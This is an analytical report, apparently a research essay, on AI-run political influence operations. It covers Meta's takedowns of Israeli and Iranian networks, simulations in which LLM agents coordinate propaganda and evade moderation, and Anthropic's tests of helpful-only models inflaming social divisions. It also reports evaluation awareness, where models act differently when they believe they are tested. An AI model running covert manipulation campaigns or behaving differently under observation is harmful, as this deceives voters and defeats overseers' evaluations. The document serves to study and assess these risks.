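- In France, Britain and Australia, it ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns. Before the French municipal elections of 2026 it also created brands to criticise candidates.
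- In Togo and Gabon, it posted partisan content.
- In Iran and Angola, it criticised the governments.
- In the United States, it aimed a small group of automated accounts at the New York mayoral campaign.

Meta believes this was an influence-for-hire business, probably working for several clients. That would explain why the grievances differed by country, since a client who pays for posts against a particular candidate has already chosen the issue. An agent could in principle have found a different grievance for each country, but Meta's explanation is simpler.

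Viginum, the French state agency that detects foreign disinformation, suspects the Israeli firm BlackCore of interfering in the French municipal elections and of operating in New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Most of those places also appear in Meta's description of the Israeli network. BlackCore claimed credit in company documents for a fourteen-week operation on behalf of an African government, according to an earlier Reuters report in the same newspaper. Meta told Reuters at the time that the network behind the African operation was tied to the one targeting France, but did not say who was responsible.

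BlackCore presented itself very differently from IntelEye. L'Orient Today reported that, before removing its online presence, BlackCore called itself "an elite influence, cyber, and technology company" and offered to help governments and political campaigns "shape narratives". BlackCore did not respond to requests for comment. The overlap in targets does not establish that BlackCore ran the network Meta removed, or that it is the second Israeli firm in the Times investigation.

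In its August report, Meta was more cautious about agents than the later headlines. It defined agentic models as systems that can plan, carry out tasks in several steps and adapt to feedback, and said it had not yet seen threat actors deploy them "extensively at scale". That does not rule out the smaller, crude deployments that the Times reported, and it is consistent with the finding by Two Six Technologies, an American technology company, that Russian and Chinese operators had not widely adopted agents. Meta also wrote that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still kept operators from fully automating their work.

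### The Iran-linked network

One of the networks in Meta's report is very probably the Iranian campaign in the Times investigation. Meta removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts in this network, and about 79,400 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The Times reported that the Iranian campaign had nearly 80,000 followers and was active in the first half of 2026, the main period that Meta's report covers. Both reports describe fake Americans in major cities who posted memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party.

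The personas were activists, students and graphic designers who claimed to live in places such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme accounts about civic affairs and used them to approach real people. The content covered partisan politics and two issues that already divided Americans, immigration and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

Meta says that the Iranian network's operators "produced and amplified content" and that AI generated some of it. It does not say how much of the planning was automated, or who chose immigration as an issue, picked the cities or decided when to post. It mentions no agents in this network. Its section on automated systems uses the Israeli operation as the example and does not mention the Iranian one.

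The officials may still be right, since they could have had intelligence on how the Iranian accounts worked, or Meta could have known more than it published. But the evidence that agents ran this network comes from the Times investigation, and Meta's report does not independently confirm it. Running 35 accounts also would not take hundreds of agents, so either most of the agents were working elsewhere or the campaign had many more accounts on platforms that Meta doesn't control.

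In another Iranian network described in the same report, people were still doing much of this work. The network targeted Azerbaijan and divided its content among separate brands, each limited to one geopolitical topic. Meta found that different operators ran the brands on different devices, so somebody had assigned people to topics. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, an assessment by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, credits AI with speeding up Iran's production of propaganda and extending the reach of its campaigns, but a model can do both without choosing the issue.

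Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* noted that the follower count is high for a state-backed campaign, but did not find the tactics especially novel. Meta estimated the reach as "moderate", and a spokesperson described the engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but none accepted. If one had accepted, the network might have reached Category Four or Five on the Breakout Scale, but the public evidence supports a lower category.

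Blizovsky suggests separating four questions in cases like these: what the technology can do, whether anyone used it, whether accounts spread the content in a coordinated way, and whether it changed how people voted. The evidence on the Iranian and IntelEye networks covers the first three but not the fourth. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, written in October after these disclosures, DiResta (2026) still treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

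### After the investigation

OpenAI announced later in October that it had shut down two more operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that the operations had used ChatGPT for fake journalist personas and for a "think-tank" that covertly spread propaganda against Ukraine. OpenAI could close those accounts because the operators were using its service. Social media platforms are mostly responsible for acting against networks built on open-weight models. Meta found the Iran-linked network through an internal investigation and shared what it knew with American law enforcement.

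## Simulated campaigns: what agents chose when given a goal

In experiments published in 2026, three research groups each built an artificial social network, filled it with software agents and ran influence campaigns on it. The researchers wrote the instructions and kept the logs, so, unlike outside observers of a real network, they knew which choices they had made and which they had left to the agents.

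### Ten campaign agents and a hashtag

The smallest of the three, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026), came mainly from the University of Southern California and appeared at The Web Conference in April. It simulated the social network X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Ten were campaign agents, and the other forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of these users already agreed with the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

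Each run lasted 50 rounds. In each round, an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others, and could then post, reply, re-share or stay silent. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag tied to one of the campaign's policy priorities. The candidate was fictitious, according to the university's press release, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). The instructions openly called each campaign agent a state-sponsored operator in an influence campaign, and the model complied.

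The researchers varied what the ten campaign agents knew about one another:

- With a common goal only, each agent knew the objective but not who else was pursuing it.
- With teammate awareness, each agent also had the names of the other nine.
- With collective decision-making, the ten also met in private every five rounds. They read a summary of how their posts had performed, and each made three recommendations. A separate agent counted these and sent back the five most popular as the group's strategy.

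The researchers ran each condition ten times. The table shows the main averages, with the simulated users' figures for comparison where the paper includes them.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammates named | Joint strategy | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another | 83% | 96% | 95% | |
| Density: share of possible links within the group that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
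| Similarity of original posts (1 means the same meaning) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in which posts two agents re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of all original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% | |
| Re-shares by simulated users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | |

The finding that drew most attention, that naming the teammates worked almost as well as letting the group plan together, is true of who interacted with whom but less true of what the agents said and amplified. The density of interactions rose as soon as the agents had the names, and planning didn't increase it further. Most of the increase in similarity and in overlapping re-shares came only with the joint strategy.

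Another problem is that the second condition changed two things at once. The prompt in the paper's appendix listed each agent's teammates, but it also ordered the agent to coordinate actively with them, adding that "Coordination is not optional". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of an order to work with them. A fourth condition, with the names but without the order, would have separated the two. The researchers nonetheless write in the main text that no agent received explicit coordination guidelines, and The Washington Times (2026) repeated that the agents coordinated without explicit instructions to do so.

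The effect on the simulated users was smaller. They re-shared more campaign posts when the agents were better organised, but still commented about once for every three posts. The mix of users who responded hardly changed, so better coordination seems to have drawn more re-shares from much the same audience.

The hashtag figures are the weakest. In the first condition, the share of posts with the hashtag had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs, more than the difference between the conditions. The figures, including the standard deviations, are also identical to those in an earlier version of the paper, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), which had only three runs per condition, so they may not include the seven later runs.

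Orlando and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigning, over 300 rounds. The conditions ranked in broadly the same order, with overlap in re-shares rising from 0.28 to 0.32 to 0.40. Models smaller than Llama 3.3 70B often failed to write campaign posts that fitted their context, so the result depends at least partly on the model's capability.

People chose the candidate and the hashtag, and therefore the issue, while the agents chose their words and whose posts to support. In the planning sessions, the agents settled on five strategies: amplify posts that are doing well, keep the message consistent, engage users who seem receptive, promote one another and use shared phrases. Real operations do the same, according to the paper. Only the advice about receptive users concerns the choice of issue, audience or timing, and it is very general.

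Chance also helped decide which agents acted and when, so the agents did not fully choose their own actions. The appendix states that a probability threshold of 0.5 determined whether an agent followed, posted or re-shared, and the earlier version mentions a random number generator.

### IO Factory: a manager and a thousand agents

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents more to decide. Schroeder, Cha and Kunst co-wrote both this paper and the earlier article on malicious AI swarms. The main experiments had 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 campaign agents. A manager with no account of its own directed the campaign agents only by sending them private guidance. Everything ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

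Before each run, the researchers specified what the campaign should change, in which direction and within what limits. One campaign had to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and another had to lower trust in public institutions.

The campaign then went round a loop:

1. The software selects some agents, and each sees a limited part of the platform, such as recent posts from accounts it follows.
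2. The model picks one action for the agent from a permitted list. If the action needs text, a second request to the model produces it.
3. A controller checks the action against the rules and, if it passes, carries it out.
4. The software records which simulated users encountered the post and recalculates their opinions.
5. The manager reads a summary of the campaign's progress and may revise its guidance, which affects what the agents do next.

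The loop ran inside ten phases taken from existing models of how influence operations work. In the early phases, the agents studied the simulated population and drafted narratives without posting anything about the campaign. In later phases, they could publish, join conversations and amplify. Once the campaign met set conditions, such as a minimum number of posts, the software moved it forward. Near the end, the campaign could return to an earlier phase or finish, depending on the manager's assessment.

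Step 4 matters most for interpreting the results. Every simulated user has a value from 0 to 10 for, say, trust in public institutions. When the user encounters a post, a language model acting as judge rates whether the post is relevant, which way it points and how persuasive it is. The software then calculates the change in the user's value:

$$\Delta = p \cdot \tau \cdot u \cdot r \cdot \lambda \cdot d \cdot \gamma$$

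Here *p* is the persuasiveness the judge assigned, *τ* is the user's trust in the source, *u* is a weight for the user, and *r* is a weight that shrinks each time the user sees the same post again. The researchers set *λ*, the rate at which opinions on this subject move. *d* is the direction of the post, and *γ* is the judge's confidence in its reading. If any factor is zero, the user's opinion does not change.

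The formula moves a simulated user's value in whatever direction the judge assigns to a post, without modeling whether the user would believe it. This almost guarantees that a campaign will shift the average its way if it gets relevant posts in front of enough users. The experiment can test whether the agents manage to produce and place such posts, and how far the average moves under these assumptions.

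Opinions also drift when nobody is campaigning, so the researchers paired each active run with a baseline run that had the same users, platform and rules but no campaign agents or manager. For each of the 13 pairs, they subtracted the baseline's change in opinion from the active run's. The baseline also lacked the extra activity of a thousand accounts, so the difference includes any effect of having more accounts on the platform.

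| Target | Change beyond the baseline, on the 0–10 scale | Processed exposures that changed an opinion value |
|---|---|---|
| Raise support for eating insects | +0.132 | 29.3% |
| Raise trust in Russia | +0.130 | 33.5% |
| Lower trust in public institutions | −0.336 | 90.4% |

All three changes are statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, at just over one percent of the scale for the first two and about three percent for the third. About half of the simulated users had an interaction involving a campaign agent's account. By the end of the campaign against public institutions, 43 percent of simulated users' measured posts were about that subject. In the other campaign, the two subjects together made up only 4 percent.

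The campaign against institutions also pushed users' opinions further apart. The measured spread of opinions ended 22 percent higher than in the baseline. This was a side effect, since the researchers had asked only for a lower average opinion, but an operator looking for a wedge issue would welcome it.

Olejnik's blog post, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, describes the work in stronger terms than the paper does. In the post, "fully autonomous" means that nobody approved individual actions once a run had begun. That fairly describes the loop, but the researchers had already set the goal and the sequence of phases. For two of the three targets, the goal also named the issue, such as raising support for eating insects, so the agent did not have to find one.

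The third target, lowering trust in public institutions, left the agents more choice. A campaign can pursue that goal through prices, a scandal or a failing hospital, and the agents had to come up with narratives, each with a core message and emotional hooks. This was the closest any of the three experiments came to letting an agent choose the issue. Even here, the researchers told the model that low trust meant seeing institutions as corrupt, captured, incompetent or abusive, which is close to a list of complaints. The published results show how far opinions moved, but not which complaints the agents preferred.

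Olejnik and colleagues also completed a run with 100,000 simulated users and 10,000 campaign agents, which showed that the system works at that size. Their evidence about opinions comes from the smaller paired runs.

### Workflows from a catalogue of tactics

Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026), at the University of Murcia in Spain, fixed much more in advance. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, they built their campaigns from the tactics and techniques in DISARM, a standard catalogue that lets analysts describe different influence operations in the same vocabulary. DISARM sorts these tactics and techniques into phases for planning, preparing and executing an operation, and numbers each technique.

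They built three workflows, which are fixed sequences of techniques:

- Narrative release introduces a new message. The researchers wrote a message about immigration, with the stated objective of dividing the audience.
- Narrative support amplifies a message that is already common. The subject was relations between China, Europe and the United States.
- Counter-narrative reaction replies to a common message and tries to undermine it. The subject was the war between Russia and Ukraine.

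In every case a person chose the workflow, the topic, the target audience, the objective and the number of campaign accounts. In the narrative release workflow, the person also set the message. In the other two, the campaign accounts first watched the discussion, and a language model identified the dominant narrative. The model then compared each new post with this narrative, and the accounts reacted only if the match was close enough.

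The software therefore makes one real choice, which message to support or attack within a topic that a person has set. It also controls timing in a sense, since the accounts act when a suitable post appears. But a fixed program governed when and how they acted, and the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the text and did the analysis. The arrangement resembles the Bangladeshi script, with the added ability to detect posts and respond to them. Buitrago López and colleagues call it "AI-enabled or hybrid" and say it falls short of full autonomy.

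Each simulation had 1,000 agents. The share of campaign accounts ranged from 0 to 45 percent, with five runs at each level. The researchers counted a simulated user as reached once that user had read at least one campaign message.

Narrative release reached more than 80 percent of users only when campaign accounts made up 30 percent of the network, a proportion unlikely on any real platform. The two reactive workflows, which attach messages to conversations people are already reading, did far better with few accounts. With campaign accounts at 4 percent of the network, counter-narrative reaction reached over 90 percent of users in four of the five runs. Narrative support usually reached over 80 percent at every proportion tested.

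Wider reach did not always bring more persuasion, however. Agreement with the supported message rose even in runs without a campaign, and narrative support added little. Counter-narrative reaction had the strongest effect on opinion. Agreement with the original message rose without a campaign but fell at every level of campaign activity. For narrative release, agreement declined without a campaign, a small campaign slowed the decline, and only a large one reversed it.

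As Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge, each workflow had its own topic, so these results can't show whether replying works better than amplifying or whether the model's opinions about Ukraine are easier to change than its opinions about China.

Unlike the IO Factory group, which used a formula, they measured opinion by giving the language model a user's profile and the posts that user had read, then asking it five questions about whether the campaign's target statement was true. They did this once before exposure and four times afterwards. They scored the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It suits the purpose poorly because it doesn't show the direction of a change and requires the five answers to add up to one. If the researchers rescaled the answers to meet that requirement, a user whose agreement fell by the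 same proportion on all five questions would appear not to have changed. They also plot the average levels of agreement, which are a better guide.

### How much the agents decided

| Decision | Southern California | IO Factory | Murcia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Issue | Researchers, through the candidate and hashtag | Researchers for insects and Russia; agents chose the complaints about institutions, within a definition | Researchers chose the topic; in two workflows the model identified the message to support or attack |
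| Audience | Agents chose whom to engage | Agents chose whom to engage, after studying the population | Researchers |
| Timing | Agents, partly by chance | Rules for each phase, with some discretion for the agents | Fixed program, triggered by matching posts |
| What each account does | Agents, partly by chance | Agents, from a permitted list | Fixed program |
| Text | Agents | Agents | Model, to the researchers' specification |

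The agents had the most freedom over small choices, such as which post to boost or whom to answer. Claude made the same kind of choice for the influence-for-hire network of 2025. In a capability test, Anthropic asked its agents to find out which disputes divide a population and to pick one, but none of the groups running these simulations did.

The experiments provide even less evidence about timing. None of the three papers describes outside events, such as riots or debates, in its simulated world. Without an election calendar, an experiment can't test whether an agent would wait for the day after early voting opens.

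### Simulated users are language models too

Two of the groups report that their campaigns changed opinions, but in both cases the opinions were generated by language models. The change is evidence about people only if language models respond to persuasion roughly as people do. Several studies have now tested this directly.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. The data consisted of 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, where only one reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Their Cohen's kappa scores were between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 means agreement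 no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

The models also made different kinds of mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of the model in the Murcia study, mostly erred by accepting arguments that had failed with the real poster, while GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting arguments that had worked. A simulated campaign might therefore succeed with one model as its audience and fail with another. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, it made the opposite error and rejected arguments far too often.

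Some of these errors could make campaigns look weaker than they are. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed people's minds 42 percent of the time, but the models accepted only 24 percent of them on average. Such replies were rare in the data, so the figures are rough. An influence operation built on a grievance depends on emotion, so tests on a simulated audience could understate its effect. The study is also limited because the posters had volunteered to be challenged and each judgment concerned a single reply, whereas a campaign repeats its message for weeks.

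Simulating what people share is a separate problem from simulating what they believe, and it matters for the Southern California study, which measured how a hashtag spread. People often share things they don't believe, for fun or to show which side they are on. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of real survey respondents in the United States and South Korea and asked them to react to false claims as those respondents would. The models' answers correlated modestly with the real ones. But the models tied sharing a claim much more closely to believing it than people do, and they largely ignored information about a person's friends and contacts.

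That gives some reason to doubt one striking result in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, the earlier version of the Southern California paper. Over 80 percent of the simulated users who already agreed with the campaign adopted its hashtag after seeing only ten campaign posts, whereas real supporters of a candidate scroll past most of what they agree with.

Some simulated users imitate real users better than others. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared the two in conversations with a chatbot. Among real users who replied, 20.5 percent pushed back when the chatbot challenged them, compared with 8.2 percent when it agreed with them. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back equally often in both situations. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the real pattern. Huang concludes that researchers should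 test each simulator for this pattern rather than assume it. None of the three campaign studies reports such a check against real people.

Ye and Ferrara, who both worked on the Southern California study, have since called for stricter standards in their field in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The team had agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Changing the layout of an agent's description, but not its content, moved the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points in one model and by one point in another. They argue that a claim about why something happens in a simulation needs checks of this sort, and that a claim about what to do in the real world needs more. The finding on teammate awareness rests on one model and on prompts that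 differed in more than the list of names, so by this standard it needs further checks.

A systematic review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that researchers who build simulations with language models had not dealt sufficiently with validation, and argued that the models may make validation harder because their workings are opaque.

None of this shows that AI-run campaigns fail to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes experiments with 171 participants, in which conversations with language models shifted people's views more than control conversations did. But the participants had agreed to have a discussion, and someone who sees a stranger's post while scrolling through social media pays much less attention.

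The three research teams mostly accept the objection. Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness", and they want to check the judge's ratings against human ones. Orlando and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings as comparisons between conditions, and note that their platform had no moderation and a higher proportion of campaign accounts than real operations have. Buitrago López and colleagues list similar gaps.

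The publicity made bolder claims. Luca Luceri, one of the Southern California researchers, said in the press release that "this is not a future threat: It's already technically possible". Olejnik wrote that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". These claims are easier to defend than they first appear because they are about the campaign agents, not the audience. A real operator could download the same models and give them much the same instructions. Ten agents that divide up themes and boost one another's posts in a simulation are really doing those things, however the simulated users respond.

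But the agents also reacted to their audience, and the artificial setting affected those choices too. The manager in IO Factory could see how far opinions had moved, while a real operator sees likes, replies and follower counts, which are a poor substitute. In the Southern California study, one agent's stated reason to re-share a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. On a real platform, an agent following that rule could spend weeks promoting a message that had appealed to nobody outside its own network.

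## Anthropic's test: finding social divisions and campaigning on them

In the three academic simulations, people mostly chose the issue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test that leaves more of this choice to the model. A system card is a developer's report on what a new model can do and how safely it behaves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The test measures whether a model can run a whole influence operation, and in one of its two scenarios the model has to work out which divisions in a society to exploit.

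### How the test works

The model operates on a mock social platform, using tools that imitate those of a real one. Besides writing posts, it has to deal with simulated moderation and efforts to counter its campaign.

Anthropic runs the test on a helpful-only version of each model, which has had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The aim is to measure what the model can do, whether or not the released version would agree to do it. (The released versions scored near zero because they generally refused from the start.)

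In the turnout scenario, a user tells the model to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through an astroturfing campaign, which poses as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. In the division scenario, the user tells the model to identify "demographic fault lines" and inflame those divisions with emotional messages suited to each group's culture.

A person sets the goal in both scenarios. In the turnout scenario, the person also names the candidate, but the model may still choose which complaints to raise. In the division scenario, the person asks for conflict and leaves the model to find the issue and the audience. No other published test comes as close to measuring how well a model chooses a grievance, though the model must also build the accounts and run the campaign.

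### What the percentages count

Each scenario has 70 success criteria, and a model's score is the average share of them it met. Anthropic said in its June card for Claude Mythos 5 that it ran each scenario nine times, three times at each of three levels of resistance from the platform. Multiplying a model's percentage score by 70 gives the approximate number of criteria it met in an average run.

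| Helpful-only model | Turnout scenario | Division scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% (29 of 70) | 34.0% (24 of 70) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% (38 of 70) | 33.7% (24 of 70) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% (42 of 70) | 42.1% (29 of 70) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.1% (40 of 70) | 46.8% (33 of 70) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% (51 of 70) | 55.1% (39 of 70) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% (47 of 70) | 46.8% (33 of 70) |

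Mythos Preview met about 29 criteria in the division scenario, five or six more than either of the two older models. Opus 4.6 did much better than Sonnet 4.6 in the turnout scenario but no better in the division scenario.

It is harder to tell what these numbers show about the model's choice of grievance. Anthropic's two example criteria are posting at realistic times for an account's stated location and revising content in response to engagement data. The first concerns whether an account looks genuine, not whether the model can pick a politically useful moment. The second could involve changing the issue or only the wording.

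Neither example is about finding a division, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 70 criteria are. A model could pick a divisive issue and still lose most of its points by mismanaging its accounts, or pick a dull issue and score well by running them competently. The 42.1% is a score for the whole campaign, so it can't be read as a score for the choice of grievance.

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. The model could not effectively manage personas and networks of accounts, coordinate content delivery or carry out social engineering (manipulating people into doing what the operator wants) at scale. Independent evaluators got results consistent with Anthropic's.

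All of these weaknesses are in execution. Anthropic did not say that the models failed to identify social divisions, which is weak evidence that they could already do so. That would not be surprising, since newspapers cover much of what divides a well-documented country.

### Why the division scenario scored lower

All six models did 8 to 21 percentage points worse in the division scenario. Anthropic gives no reason for this in the April card. The later results don't give much support to one possible explanation, that models are worse at finding a grievance than at pursuing a target someone has given them.

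In June, Anthropic described where Mythos 5 fell short of Opus 4.8. In the division scenario, Mythos 5 struggled to keep its accounts coordinated after the simulated social media and messaging platforms flagged them as inauthentic. In the turnout scenario, its accounts behaved in ways that made them easier to detect. Both are failures in managing a network of accounts, and neither suggests that Mythos 5 had trouble choosing what to campaign about.

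The scenarios also have separate lists of criteria, so one list may be harder. The best evidence for this comes from July, when Anthropic rebuilt the test and reran some of the same models. Opus 4.8 had scored 18 percentage points lower in the division scenario than in the turnout scenario. On the new test, it scored three points higher in the division scenario, out of a possible 32. The model had not changed, so the original gap must have depended at least partly on how Anthropic built and scored the scenarios.

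The models' ranking also changed. Opus 4.8 had scored higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios on the old test. On the new one, Mythos 5 was three points ahead in the turnout scenario and half a point behind in the division scenario. Small differences between models on either version of the test probably don't mean much.

### The test after July

Anthropic introduced the new version in the system card for Claude Opus 5. It wrote that platforms' defences and influence operators' methods had both become more sophisticated, so the test needed stronger simulated defences and had to require more of the model. The two scenarios stayed the same.

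The model now has to run a campaign lasting several weeks across more than one simulated platform. Setting up accounts takes more steps than before, and the environment bans accounts and limits how fast they can act. The model can also now read replies to its own posts, which can help it choose issues by showing why a message with few likes failed.

In some runs, the operator changes the campaign's objective partway through. This tests whether the model can adapt, but it also adds a human decision to a test of autonomy. A model that has found a dispute that is useful to the campaign may have to drop it because the operator has asked for something else.

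Anthropic also replaced the 70 criteria with a 32-point score, which it intended to be more objective and consistent. It now runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. It publishes only the median score at the hardest level. These are the scores up to September 2026, when Anthropic added Claude Mythos 5.1.

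| Helpful-only model | Turnout scenario, out of 32 | Division scenario, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Converting these scores to percentages and comparing them with the old ones would be misleading, because the tasks and scoring are different and the old figures were averages over all difficulty levels.

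A model's median could also be high even if three of its eight campaigns had collapsed, and Anthropic does not publish the spread. An operator who can start again after a failure might not mind, but for one who could be identified from a single exposed network, the failures matter as much as the typical run.

In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was still "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation", but two months later it could not make the same judgment about Mythos 5.1.

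### The two tiers of harmful manipulation

Anthropic uses the test to help decide whether a model has reached either of two capability thresholds in a company policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive influence operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. In September, Anthropic gave a fuller definition of Tier 2, which also requires the model to be able to build relationships by itself, exploit people's trust, and change someone's beliefs over a long period without the person noticing.

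Neither definition mentions the choice of issue. Tier 1 is about infrastructure, which a model can build for a campaign that people have planned in full. "Systematic targeting" in Tier 2 covers the choice of audience, but a model could do that for a campaign about a grievance that someone else picked.

Anthropic also does not say in the card what the 10% is a percentage of. It could be steps, working hours or decisions, and these give very different figures. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, took a tiny share of the steps but made all of the selection decisions.

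A model could therefore reach Tier 2 without choosing a wedge issue, and a model that is very good at choosing them could still fall short because it can't keep its accounts from being banned.

### Why Anthropic called the September result inconclusive

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it associates with Tier 2, but classified Tier 2 as "inconclusive" for this model because the test seems to be saturated and the targets are simulated.

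Without a published cut-off, it is not clear where that range begins. In the division scenario, Opus 5 scored 26.0 and was "well below" autonomous capability, while Mythos 5.1 scored 28.5 and was in the range. If the company judges each scenario by its median score, Opus 5 was at most 2.5 points below the boundary for this one, which is hard to reconcile with "well below". However, the gap in the turnout scenario was six points, and the July judgement may have rested on more than the scores.

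A test is saturated when the models being compared score at or near its maximum, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, which left little room for a higher score. Anthropic wrote that the test no longer clearly separates levels of capability near the threshold.

This is a good reason not to guess how far beyond Tier 2 the model might be, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has reached Tier 2. If the range is right, a score inside it should count, however little room there is above. The objection holds only if the simulated campaign is easier than what Tier 2 requires, so that a model could do nearly everything in the test and still fail in a real operation. That may well be so, but then Mythos 5.1 could be somewhat short of Tier 2 or comfortably past it and get about the same score.

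The other reason is stronger. Claude plays the users the campaign is trying to influence, and the studies of simulated audiences found that language models are poor stand-ins for people in studying persuasion. Parts of Tier 2 depend on effects on real people. Anthropic mentions whether someone comes to trust the model during an interaction, and whether a change of belief lasts afterwards.

The objection applies less to some parts of Tier 2, though. Evaluators can tell from the logs whether a model ran a campaign from start to finish, targeted it systematically and needed little help, even if every reader was artificial. Anthropic draws a similar distinction, writing that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 "demonstrates operational capability in running influence campaigns" but that its effect on real people is unproven.

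When Anthropic summarised Tier 2 in June, it mentioned only the operational conditions, not the interpersonal one. Under that shorter definition, the use of simulated people would be a less serious obstacle to a verdict on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it added the interpersonal condition later or left it out of the summary.

Simulation causes another problem, which Anthropic does not list among its reasons: a model may behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs of this in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts and 43% of those from its successor, Mythos 5.2. In those transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures come from a separate audit of the models' behaviour, and the helpful-only version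 may behave differently. It isn't clear whether such awareness would make a model hold back here or campaign more boldly because no real voter could be harmed. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

The September classification applies to Mythos 5.1, which was Anthropic's strongest Mythos model only briefly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November. The system card for the new models again has a section on malicious influence campaigns, which is listed in the table of contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

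### What a better test would measure

Anthropic is developing a new evaluation that it wants to be more realistic, but has not described the design.

The most obvious improvement would be to use real participants, as researchers have already done to test persuasion in conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study published by the UK AI Security Institute in June 2026, which compared leading models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers in nearly 20,000 conversations. The models moved people's views about five points more than the human experts, and also got people to give more of their own money to charity.

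That makes it harder to dismiss Mythos 5.1's high scores on the ground that Claude was the only audience. But Tadepalli also argues that this ability has not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of AI persuasion on the scale the studies suggest. Covert campaigns are hard to observe, so some effect could have gone unnoticed.

A test of Tier 2 would need to follow people for weeks, ask about their beliefs again after the campaign ended, and compare them with people who saw no campaign. Testing only conversations with people who have agreed to talk would not be enough. Tier 2 also concerns manipulation that the target doesn't notice, which makes it hard to get participants' consent without undermining the deception. Volunteers could join a closed network knowing that some of the accounts were artificial, but not which ones or what they were promoting. They would probably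 be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the results might understate the effect. Researchers could not ethically inflame a real ethnic or religious dispute among them, so they would have to use a milder or invented one.

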